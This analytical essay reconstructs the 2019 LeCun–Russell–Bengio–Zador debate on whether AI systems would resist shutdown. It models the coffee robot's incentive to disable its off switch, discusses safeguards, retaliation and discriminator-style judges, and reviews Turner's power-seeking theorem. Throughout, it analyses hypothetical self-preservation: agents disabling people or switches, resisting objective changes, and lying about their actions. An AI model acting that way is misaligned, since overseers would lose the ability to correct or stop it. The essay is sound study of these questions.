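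This challenges the goal premise, and Russell's article answers only half of the challenge. Etzioni supposed that a dangerous machine would have to invent its own goals. Russell can reply, as he does to LeCun, that the objective people give it is enough. But a system can also be intelligent without autonomy if it only answers questions and leaves every action to a person. A route planner that suggests the motorway and then waits has no reason to resist a stop button, however good its routes are. Russell would have to argue that people will not keep their machines so limited. He had an argument for this available in 2019, since a taxi company earns more from a car that drives itself than from one that gives advice. Naam thought the market discouraged autonomy, because nobody would buy a car with its own opinions about where to go. But a driverless taxi doesn't need such opinions to resist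 being shut down, only a reward for arriving and some way to disable its stop button.

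## The 2019 Facebook thread, step by step

Like Etzioni, LeCun thought people were confusing intelligence with something else, in his case the instinct to survive. He and Russell argued about this through journalists for years before debating each other directly. In September 2015 LeCun told Jane Wakefield, in the BBC's *Intelligent Machines*, that robots taking over the world were "not realistic at all". He said people harm each other because of drives such as self-preservation and a need for food, which leads to a need for power. Human brains come with these drives, but he saw "absolutely no reason" to put them into robots.

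In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell complained that people talk of switching the machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". He criticised LeCun by name in the 2017 *Vanity Fair* interview that contains the line about fetching the coffee. According to the passage LeCun later pasted into Facebook, Russell said LeCun "keeps saying that there's no reason why machines would have any self-preservation instinct", and called this "simply and mathematically false". He added that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms".

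LeCun had told the BBC that nobody has a reason to build the drive in, but Russell was attacking a different claim, that a machine won't end up with one anyway. Even if LeCun was right about the first claim, he could be wrong about the second, which he needed to conclude that takeovers are unrealistic. His own account of human drives counts against that second claim. If a need for food can lead people to want power, then one built-in goal has produced another that nobody built in. LeCun didn't explain why a robot's goals would be different.

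### Horns, elephants and orangutans

Zador and LeCun made their full case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because of how humans evolved. Our ancestors were social and often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped an individual gain rank and have offspring. But intelligence is a tool, like horns or claws, and it doesn't create a wish to dominate "any more than horns do". The survival instinct evolved separately, and even the simplest organisms have it. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct unless engineers add one.

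Zador and LeCun use other animals to support this. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. The males of both species do fight over access to females, so Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

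This argument is stronger than the jokes about Terminators suggest. Orangutans are clever and want fruit, and controlling the forest would presumably get them more of it. If intelligence and a goal were enough to make an animal seek power, orangutans would seek it. They mostly don't, so an intelligent agent can have goals without trying to take over, and perhaps engineers can build one like that. Boudry makes a related point about the word "goal" in *What Does AI Want?* In an evolved creature, it means a bundle of drives that hold in every situation and include a deep impulse to survive, while in a computer program it means a narrow target with no sense of self.

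But the animals are evidence about dominance, and Russell's argument is about survival. An orangutan that doesn't want to dominate others will still try to escape someone who wants to kill it. Every animal has a survival instinct, as Zador and LeCun say, so no animal can show how a clever agent without one would behave. An AI that didn't evolve lacks one source of self-preservation, but Russell was talking about a different one.

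The article also agrees with more of Russell's case than its tone suggests. It defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge "in pursuit of a goal", which is close to the goal premise. It also says that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. It does not discuss whether pursuing a goal might itself be a reason to stay switched on. The nearest it comes to the safeguard premise is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people. That is an awkward example, because many of Asimov's stories are about how his laws go wrong.

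LeCun had a more careful view than this. The article mentions HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew, as an example of the science-fiction cliché. But in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called HAL a case of value misalignment. He said, as Russell could have, that if people give a machine an objective without constraints such as not killing anyone, "the machine, given the power, will do stupid things" to achieve it. He compared the missing constraints to laws, which stop people from doing bad things they would otherwise do.

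### Physics, viruses and the stock market

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the argument took place in the comments. Ben Pace copied most of it to LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and fixed some typos. The French site Parlons Futur published its own selection, *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, which leaves out several speakers but includes an exchange about physics that Pace's copy lacks. The wording is almost identical where the two overlap.

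In the physics exchange, a commenter named Chris Rose asked what advantage superintelligence would give anyone in a fistfight. LeCun agreed that physics sets limits, since heat restricts how much computing fits into a given space and the speed of light restricts how fast the parts can communicate. He concluded that a smarter machine will be larger, need more power and be easier to attack. When another commenter said that nobody could predict what such a mind would do, LeCun replied that a virus cannot predict what you will do either, but can still kill you. He said that if an AI threatened people, they could build a second system with the same resources "whose only purpose will be to disable the first one".

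In all of this, LeCun is disputing the means premise by saying that people would win the fight. The virus is a strange example, however. It does show that a stupid thing can defeat a clever one, but viruses are dangerous because they copy themselves and spread. Software can do this too, but a large building full of computers cannot, and LeCun pictured the AI as the building. Nobody in the surviving exchange asked him what would happen if the program had already copied itself to other buildings.

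Elliot Olds then wrote that smart people worry about AI because of instrumental convergence. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, he wrote, because a shutdown would interfere with making money, "unless we do something special to counteract this". He told LeCun he had never seen him address this point directly.

Olds's comment is the clearest short statement of Russell's argument in the thread. It includes the safeguard premise, which Russell's coffee slogan leaves out. Olds's complaint was also fair, because neither the BBC interview nor the article had addressed the point.

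### Russell's toy MDP

Russell then gave the example of an MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. The MDP also contains a "human" (the quotation marks are his) who has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off. The agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent "will necessarily press that button" as part of the optimal solution, without hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He ended by saying this point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation".

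Whether "necessarily" is correct depends on details Russell left out, such as whether pressing the button reduces the agent's reward. If the claim holds, it is a good answer to the article, because Zador and LeCun had written as though a machine would need an instinct to protect itself, and the machine in Russell's example protects itself without one.

But Russell was wrong to say that nobody could address the point. His example makes all four premises true by definition: the agent maximises a reward, being switched off would lose it, the button works, and nobody has included a safeguard. A critic can accept the mathematics and still ask whether engineers will ever build a real machine that meets all four conditions, which no toy MDP can settle.

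### LeCun's five points

Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun first restated the coffee argument, including the claim that the robot might kill you if you get in the way. Russell would probably have accepted this summary as fair. LeCun then gave five replies.

| LeCun's reply | Premise it attacks | Who answered it in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to survive | Shutdown | Nobody |
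| Only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms | Safeguard | Richard Mallah and Russell |
| Designers would have a way to add new terms when they see bad behaviour | Safeguard | Bengio, in part |
| Even a superintelligent machine is limited by physics and open to physical attack | Means | Nobody |
| A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing resources | Means | Nobody directly |

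The first reply is true but doesn't cover Russell's case, in which the human may switch the agent off before the coffee arrives. It also doesn't cover Olds's stock trader, whose job is never finished. LeCun presumably had such jobs in mind when he mentioned open-ended objectives in his second reply.

LeCun's third reply matters most because it is his answer to every mistake the designers fail to foresee. It assumes that the machine will let people change its objective. Suppose the coffee robot's owners want to change its objective to fetching tea. It would fetch less coffee after the change, so it has a reason to avoid the change, just as it has a reason to avoid the off switch. Bostrom had already argued that an agent has reason to protect its goals. Nobody in the thread made this argument to LeCun, which is surprising in Russell's case because it was his best available reply.

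LeCun's fifth reply, that a second machine could defeat the first, assumes that both have "similar amounts of computing resources". People would need to notice the problem, have the second machine ready, and give it enough computers before the first acquired more. LeCun says the second would win because "specialized machines always beat general ones", but he gives no evidence for this. Somebody would also have to write the second machine's objective, and could get it wrong.

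He then quoted the *Vanity Fair* passage "where Stuart calls me stupid". The passage doesn't use the word "stupid", though its phrase "in very simple terms" is nearly as impolite. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it would only matter in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards.

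LeCun had changed his position since speaking to the BBC. He no longer claimed that a machine wouldn't protect itself unless somebody built in the drive. He accepted that a machine with a bare objective might protect itself, but denied that competent people would build one. So by this point in the thread, Russell and LeCun agreed about the toy MDP and disagreed about the safeguard premise, though neither of them said so.

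### Retaliation, arithmetic and brakes

Zador objected to a different part of Russell's example, the assumption that switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that isn't omnipotent would take a considerable risk by killing people, because they would retaliate and might build "protector robots" armed at least as well as the coffee robots. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing all humans is the best plan in only a vanishingly small share of possible situations.

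The first half of this attacks the means premise in the right place, because retaliation can leave the robot much worse off if it tries to prevent its shutdown. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered", but this is false for a robot that weighs the consequences of countering it. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will switch the robot off, and attacking that person creates a one-in-two chance that somebody else will, the robot is more likely to get the coffee by leaving that person alone.

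The forcefield, however, supports Russell's argument, because he was warning about a robot that nobody can switch off, even if it never hurts anyone. Zador had also changed the example from one human near the switch to all of humanity, which made the robot's plan look sillier than it was.

Russell sarcastically asked whether 2+2 isn't 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had only claimed that switching off the human was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it. He objected to the forcefield, saying that a robot nobody could ever switch off was "one of the things we are trying to avoid". He called the protector robots "frankly terrifying" and added that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would probably approve.

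Russell was right about his MDP, but he didn't answer Zador's question about whether the MDP resembles the world. He also never explained what was terrifying about defensive robots. He wrote only his remark about the NRA on the subject, though LeCun proposed defensive systems several times and considered them one of his main answers.

LeCun wrote that Russell's worries were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that his own other measures were there in case those terms failed. He compared Russell's argument to a warning that people will die if carmakers leave out the brakes. He agreed that this was true but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He also described Russell as arguing that survival emotions would inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour. Here LeCun stopped stating Russell's argument fairly, because Russell had said twice that the danger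 doesn't require emotions.

The comparison with brakes leaves out the robot's incentive to disable its off switch. The coffee robot delivers more coffee if the switch is broken, and Russell assumes that it can work this out. A car doesn't reach its destination more often when its brakes are broken, and it couldn't break them on purpose anyway. Engineers know a great deal about brakes that wear out, but much less about how to design brakes for a car that would benefit from cutting them. Nobody in the thread made this point.

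LeCun also made a new argument, that instrumental subgoals "are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he said, nobody could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate.

LeCun's claim is wrong in an MDP, where a subgoal is worth whatever it adds to the final objective, which can be the objective's entire value. A woman with no built-in drive to catch the 6:10 train will run for it if it is the only one that will get her to her own wedding. The claim is more plausible for real animals, and perhaps for machines that learn by trial and error. Such agents don't calculate the value of each subgoal, and an orangutan may never work out that ruling the forest would bring it more fruit. If trained machines are similar, the goal premise is too weak for Russell's argument. Nobody responded to this point, which was one of LeCun's more interesting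 arguments.

### Rossi's question and Bengio's summary

Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, asked LeCun's question more politely: "Why would we build machines that are not aligned to our values?" She wrote that it would be odd to build a machine that can fetch coffee and kill people without also teaching it that getting coffee doesn't justify killing anyone. She admitted that aligning machines was not easy and was still a research challenge.

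Two people answered her, and both dealt with the safeguard premise. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said that there are too many caveats for anyone to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said that building misaligned machines is "what we are doing, all the time", because the standard model assumes that the objective is fixed and known. He gave three examples:

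- social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks;
- Google's photo software, trained to minimise the total number of labelling errors, which had labelled the developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as gorillas;
- fossil-fuel companies that maximise profit, an example he credited to the computer scientist Danny Hillis.

Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. "We need to change the way we do AI," he wrote.

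This is the best answer anyone gave to LeCun's question about why people would be so stupid. Capable people at rich companies had chosen bad objectives. However, none of the three examples is a machine that resists being switched off. Google changed the photo software after it labelled people horribly.

Bengio then tried to sum up the debate. In his account, LeCun and Zador said that people would be stupid to give AI an instinct for dominance, and Russell replied that dangerous behaviour could arise without one, through value misalignment and subgoals. LeCun and Zador answered that people would be stupid not to program in laws to protect humans. Russell doubted that anyone could write such laws without leaving gaps for a powerful AI to exploit. LeCun and Zador then proposed defensive robots. Bengio guessed from the remark about the NRA that Russell thought armed robots could make things worse,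 since they might be misaligned too.

Bengio wrote that it all came down to whether people could handle value misalignment. He thought it seemed reasonable to believe they could, but was "afraid that it's not clear we can for sure". He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. If failure meant the death of everyone on Earth, a 0.1% chance of it would mean nearly 8 million expected deaths, so Russell would have a point even at those odds. Neither LeCun nor Zador gave a figure themselves.

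Bengio was a good moderator. He got LeCun to answer Russell, and he stated each side's argument in terms that side mostly accepted. But his summary changed the subject from whether a machine would let us switch it off to the much broader question of whether we can handle value misalignment, and hardly anyone mentioned the off switch afterward. He also left out Zador's point about retaliation and LeCun's point about finished tasks, and neither came up again.

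Bengio added his own concern, asking how anyone could guarantee, even with safeguards, that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power. This directly challenged LeCun's view of the safeguard premise, because LeCun had assumed that competent people would be in charge. LeCun replied to other parts of the summary but not to this question.

Zador agreed with much of the summary, including that value alignment "is not a solved problem". He still thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from more serious issues, and gave social media's effects on politics as an example of an unintended surprise. He also suggested that finding X and Y such that X+Y=4 was a better analogy than 2+2. He compared the killer coffee robot to the solution X=642, Y=−638, which is correct but which he considered neither natural nor likely.

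The equation X+Y=4 neatly illustrates that a possible plan may be a strange one. But all its solutions are equally correct, whereas a maximiser ranks its plans and takes the best, even if it's strange. Russell didn't respond.

### Laws, firmware and a biased judge

LeCun said that humanity has been correcting misaligned values for millennia. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws deter adults from stealing. He said societies even control corporations and governments, which he described as superhuman and superintelligent. He admitted that this "occasionally fails", and called that failure a more immediate existential threat than AI.

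He thought machines would be much easier to control than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, if necessary by changing its firmware. He said autonomous systems should also have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them good behaviour without reprogramming them. He expected mistakes, as there were with early jetliners that lost their wings, but he didn't think anyone would build an existential threat by accident, since such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

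Bengio called these good points and hoped that machines that learned values might cope with the unexpected better than machines following hard rules. But he couldn't rule out future systems clever enough to "foil our attempts at setting objective functions". This is as close as anyone in the thread came to saying that a machine might resist having its objective changed. LeCun replied that if people can build systems that powerful, they can build equally powerful ones to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs".

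A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more convincing fakes. LeCun was proposing that one AI should judge another in the same way.

Bengio, whose laboratory's researchers had invented GANs, pointed out that models trained to judge in this way tend to be biased. In a GAN, if the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps training against it, the generator ends up producing only the kind of output that the discriminator rates highest. Under LeCun's proposal, an AI trained to satisfy a fixed judge of good behaviour may likewise learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of behaving well.

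This was the most useful exchange in the thread. LeCun named a mechanism, and Bengio explained how it fails. LeCun could have answered that the judge should keep learning, as it does in a working GAN, but he didn't reply. In the same comment, Bengio praised Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about its objective and avoids actions that might hurt people. He also agreed with LeCun that all this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. Bengio was already closer to Russell in 2019 on what needed research, years before he publicly sided against LeCun.

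LeCun also replied to Bengio's summary by saying that his defensive systems would be like police, not an army, and that their "jurisdiction" would cover only AI systems. He added that they were all "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI.

### Facebook's clicks and the oil companies

LeCun had cited his own employer, Facebook, as an example of people correcting objectives quickly. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also acted against clickbait.

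Russell wrote that Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks "makes my point for me", because Facebook had stopped on finding that clicks were the wrong objective. LeCun had said that people would have to be very stupid to put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. Russell replied that Facebook's platform was super-powerful, even if it wasn't super-smart, because it was connected to billions of people for hours every day. "And yet they put the wrong objective function ..." he wrote. "QED." He admitted that Facebook had been able to reset the system, but he assumed that it was still optimising some fixed objective. He said that its place inside a company designed to maximise profit "means we cannot switch it off".

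LeCun found the story "unremarkable". Nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so when bad effects appear, people correct them.

The example supported both men. It showed that clever engineers do deploy bad objectives at enormous scale, as Russell argued, so LeCun could no longer treat such mistakes as a fantasy. LeCun showed that people can correct them, though he gave no evidence about how much harm was done first. On the narrower question of shutdown, the example slightly favours LeCun, since the ranking software did nothing to stop Facebook's engineers from changing it. But the software had no way to detect or prevent the change, so the means premise was false and we can learn little from the case about more capable machines. As for "we cannot switch it off", the obstacle Russell described was a company that wanted to make money, which is a different problem from a machine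 protecting itself.

Russell then disputed LeCun's claim that existential threats must be explicitly designed. Many people consider climate change an existential or near-existential threat, he said, and nobody designed it to be one. People created the profit-maximising corporation, and fossil-fuel companies became so powerful that they began planning for global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race". He compared the damage to what economists call externalities, harms that do not appear in the objective of whoever causes them. Governments can tax pollution because they can measure it, he argued, but nobody knows how to measure or tax the manipulation of people's preferences. He concluded that designers should generally avoid using reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people.

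Climate change is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, if one accepts that it is that dangerous. It also weakens his comparison with laws, because the companies spent money to influence society's rules rather than simply obeying them. This is the only example in the thread of something that maximises a fixed objective working to stop people from correcting it. But a company is made of people, who have careers, fears and all the other drives LeCun had been talking about since 2015, so its behaviour isn't good evidence about a machine without those drives.

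LeCun didn't respond to the point about fossil fuels. He repeated that societies shape behaviour through incentives and need to be able to change them, which is what Russell said had failed.

### "Essentially no AI system today is autonomous"

Russell called LeCun's remark about the sex of angels "a very weak argument". He said the objection that Omohundro and others had raised applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, which includes nearly all existing AI. People could see that this would be a problem, he argued, without knowing how a future system will achieve its objective better than today's systems do.

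LeCun replied that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". Engineers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, he said, and it then carries out its task "with no regards to the objective", so it cannot depart from what it has learned. He added that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies for achieving an objective in the real world. Such machines existed in games and simple simulations, but their learning methods were far too inefficient for practical use elsewhere.

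This denies the goal premise and gives a reason, which LeCun had not done in the article. For example, when a program is trained to recognise cats in photographs, an algorithm adjusts it to reduce its errors. After training, the program takes in a photograph and outputs the word "cat". It doesn't work out how to reduce its errors, and it has no reason to stop anyone from deleting it. Russell had said that the argument covers "pretty much all present-day AI systems" because they optimise fixed objectives, but in a system like this, only the training algorithm does the optimising.

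Russell didn't answer in either copy of the thread. He could reasonably have replied that LeCun was describing 2019, since LeCun wrote "as of today", and that companies had good reason to build machines that plan. But he would then have had to give up the claim about nearly all present-day AI.

LeCun ended with a list of points on which he thought they might agree:

- nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives;
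- people must therefore be able to update objectives;
- they must update them whenever bad effects appear;
- they should have an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate a child.

He wrote that perhaps they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building systems that had badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives and were powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

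LeCun's list concedes a lot, and Russell could have agreed with most of it. The word "somehow" leaves unexplained how an objective could become unmodifiable. Russell's side had an explanation, which is that a capable machine has a reason to stop people from modifying its objective, but nobody in the thread gave it to LeCun. Russell didn't respond to the list at all. Bengio answered that as agents become more powerful, they find it easier to exploit misalignment and the mistakes do more harm, which "does not leave much time and warning to react". That is a reason to doubt LeCun's third point, but it doesn't address machines that resist correction.

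### What readers made of it

More than thirty later posts and comments on LessWrong and related forums link to Pace's copy of the thread, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One reader there found it valuable for understanding experts who aren't worried, who in the reader's summary believe that alignment will be easy and that controlling AI will be easy enough to cover any gaps. The same reader called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and was glad that Pace had copied it out. Others found the debate unhelpful. The researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) wrote in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that it was not "particularly illuminating" and that he doubted anyone had significantly changed their mind.

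*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), an essay posted on LessWrong a month later, offers LeCun a better defence than he had given himself. It describes two robots. The first is a sort of robotic vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, whose programmers have decided in advance what coffee is and where to take it. It might scald somebody's ankle but has no way to do anything worse. The second can carry out requests nobody trained it for, from fetching coffee to curing Alzheimer's disease. When someone says "fetch the coffee", it has to work out whose coffee they mean and how much they want. It also has to realise that it shouldn't download a picture of a cup or freeze the coffee to avoid spilling it.

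A robot that gets all of this right understands a great deal about what people want, so it is unclear why it would conclude that killing someone on the way still counts as success. The essay suggests that it may be harder than expected to build a generally intelligent machine without getting "at least some safeguards for free". On this view, Russell's example is persuasive because readers imagine the second robot's abilities combined with the first robot's crude objective.

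One commenter replied that the second robot's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that its good behaviour with coffee doesn't show how it would pursue that objective. The commenter suggested it might breed a new race of beings whose requests are very easy to satisfy, and lie about it if anyone asked. The scenario is far-fetched, but the commenter is right to separate understanding what people want from having that as an objective, as Russell had done in his reply to Brooks. The essay's author accepted the distinction but answered that the argument now depended on fairly subtle questions about language, competence and correction, so Russell should not have called his point trivial.

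## The coffee robot as a worked decision problem

Russell called the coffee robot a simple mathematical observation, but neither he nor anyone who answered him gave numbers for it. A few numbers are enough to test both his claim and the objections to it.

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and everything else is worth 0. On the way it passes a person who will switch it off with probability p = 0.01. The robot can leave this person alone or first press a button that disables them. Initially, we assume that pressing the button carries no penalty, takes no time and always works.

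- Leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
- Pressing the button is worth 1.

So the robot presses the button. The gain is always exactly p, which means that under these conditions Russell was right that any chance of shutdown, "however small", is enough reason to press it. The button doesn't have to be reliable. If it fails half the time, with no consequences, pressing it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995, still more than the 0.99 from not pressing it.

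The robot disables a person for an expected gain of one-hundredth of a cup of coffee because pressing the button carries no penalty. Most of the objections in the thread amount to adding a penalty.

### Retaliation, delay and penalties

Zador objected that people would retaliate. If pressing the button leads somebody else to shut the robot down with probability q, pressing has an expected value of 1 − q, so the robot is better off pressing only when q is smaller than p. At q = 0.05 the expected value is 0.95, and the robot leaves the person alone. LeCun's second machine, built to neutralise the first, has the same effect because it also raises q.

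The threat of retaliation deters violence when shutdown is unlikely. But the robot will compare every way of preventing shutdown. If quietly disconnecting the switch carries only a 0.002 chance of provoking a shutdown, that option has an expected value of 0.998, and the robot will choose it instead. The threat is also least effective when people most need to switch the robot off. A p of 0.01 describes a passer-by who might switch it off. If its owner has noticed something wrong and is walking towards the switch, p may be 0.9, and the robot will leave her alone only if it expects retaliation with a probability above 0.9.

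Delay can also give the robot a reason not to press the button. If pressing takes one step and the robot's discount factor γ is 0.95 per step, pressing is worth 0.95, compared with 0.99 for going straight for the coffee. Pressing is better only if p is greater than 1 − γ, or 0.05 here. Russell's "however small" is therefore false for any robot that discounts the future and has to spend a step on the button. On long jobs, though, the delay gives the robot little reason not to press, because the risk of shutdown builds up while the delay stays at one step. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown at each step, p is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000.

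LeCun's safeguard term is a penalty k for disabling the person. Pressing is then worth 1 − k, and if the goal is worth V instead of 1, the penalty deters the robot only if k exceeds p × V. For one cup of coffee and p = 0.01, even a small penalty is enough, provided it exceeds 0.01. A penalty larger than V works at every p, since p cannot exceed 1. Retaliation cannot give that guarantee, because q cannot exceed 1 either. In this model, the safeguard term is the strongest objection to Russell.

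A penalty is an easy fix only if designers can attach it to the right behavior. A penalty for pressing the button doesn't deter the robot from disconnecting the switch. A penalty for anything that lowers the chance of shutdown is too broad, because it would penalize a robot for walking faster and so spending less time within reach of the switch. Designers also can't make up for a poorly targeted penalty by making it enormous. If each trip to the kitchen carries a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally hurting someone, and the penalty for that is 10 million, the expected penalty is 10 per trip and the robot never fetches any coffee.

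Put together, disabling the person pays only if

$$\gamma(1-q)V - k > (1-p)V$$

The two sides of the 2019 argument considered the objections one at a time, but the losses they describe add up. With V = 1, p = 0.01, q = 0.005, γ = 0.997 and k = 0.003, none of the three losses would stop the robot by itself. Together they reduce the value of pressing to 0.989, just below the 0.99 from leaving the person alone. If the owner then starts walking towards the switch and p rises to 0.9, leaving her alone is worth 0.1, and the three losses together are far too small to stop the robot from pressing.

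### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first point was that the robot has no reason to survive once it has brought the coffee. In the model, V falls to 0 on delivery, so both options are worth nothing and the slightest downside to interfering with people is enough to make the robot leave them alone. Bostrom's worry about a machine that keeps checking its finished work still applies, but the incentive to resist is tiny. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the cup arrived, only 0.001 is still at stake, and a 1% chance of shutdown puts just 0.00001 at risk.

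Suppose instead that the robot brings coffee every morning and discounts each later day by a factor of γ = 0.99. After today's delivery, the future cups are worth 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99. A 1% chance of permanent shutdown now lowers its expected value by 0.99 of a cup, about a hundred times as much as in the original example. A penalty of 0.5 no longer deters it, even though that is fifty times what the one-cup robot required.

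LeCun is therefore right about single errands but not about ongoing jobs. Designers might split the job into separate errands by making the robot value only the current day's coffee. That would keep the stake at 1, but the robot would then have no reason to order more beans.

| Objection | Disabling the person pays only if | What happens as the robot grows more powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | q < p | q falls, unless the defenders improve as fast |
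| Delay | 1 − γ < p | A faster robot loses less time |
| Safeguard term | k < p × V | k stays the same, but the robot can find more actions that avoid it and take on goals with a higher V |
| Finished task | Something of value is still to come | No change |

Retaliation and delay are therefore unreliable safeguards against a machine that keeps improving. LeCun could reply that q depends on relative power and that people's defences will improve too. That is possible, but safety would then depend on those defences never falling behind. The finished task is the only objection in the table that doesn't depend on the robot being weak or on someone foreseeing how it might misbehave.

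### Turner's theorem about most goals

The calculation covers one goal, but Russell had claimed that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to survive. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was already working on that wider claim when the Facebook argument began. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues cite the thread as an example of the dispute they hoped to clarify. They published the work in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Russell's centre at Berkeley funded three of them, including Turner.

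"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" starts with a finite Markov decision process and removes the rewards, leaving only the states and the actions that connect them. It then examines how often a particular action would be optimal across all the ways of assigning rewards to the states.

Suppose a robot can let itself be switched off or go into the hallway. From the hallway it can choose one of three final states: serving coffee, serving tea or cleaning the floor. It stays for ever in whichever final state it reaches, being off included, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. Now hand out the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four final states. There are 24 ways to do this, and the symmetry argument runs as follows:

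1. Take any assignment that gives "off" the highest reward, so that the robot does best by letting itself be switched off.
2. Swap the rewards of "off" and "coffee". Coffee now has the highest reward, so the robot does best by staying on.
3. Swapping again restores the original assignment, so two different assignments never lead to the same swapped one.
4. Therefore at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour being switched off.

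Tea and floor-cleaning can each take the place of coffee in step 2, so three assignments favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, or 18 against 6. With a thousand tasks instead of three, "off" would be best in only one case out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which step 4 holds whenever the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can only stay on the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

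They also define the power of a state, as the average over possible goals of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. A robot in the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three.

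Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that optimal agents always seek power. From a starting point, one road leads to three destinations, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only one goal in three, because agents with the other goals save time on the direct road.

The result about shutdown also requires that the robot care about later rewards. In the hallway example, a robot that cares only about the next step compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hallway, and being off has the higher reward in half of all possible reward assignments.

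### What the theorem leaves out

In his review of the 2019 thread, Turner wrote that the debaters should have been discussing how likely it was, given the environment and their beliefs about the machine's objective, that seeking power would be optimal or that training would produce a machine that seeks it. He said no one had realised this. That is a little unfair to Zador, who had claimed that killing everybody is the best plan in almost no situations. Zador's mistake was to estimate how often violence is optimal instead of how often avoiding shutdown is.

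Turner's criticism also applies to his own theorem, which gives a proportion of possible reward functions, because designers do not pick theirs at random. The paper concedes that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function". It also warns that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the results don't prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. Yet its position is close to Russell's, since it states that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) went further and wrote that since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

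By May 2023, eleven months later, he had changed his mind about how much this mattered. He added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal December 2019 account of the theorem. The note called the account "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what rewards do.

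The theorem treats the reward as something the finished machine tries to maximise. In actual training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust a neural network, and the resulting network doesn't necessarily try to maximise them. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee might learn many habits for finding cups and carrying them level, but have nothing in it that estimates how a shutdown would affect its total reward, in which case it would walk past the button.

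LeCun had made much the same complaint at the end of the thread, and the researcher who proved the main theorem on Russell's side later made it about his own work.

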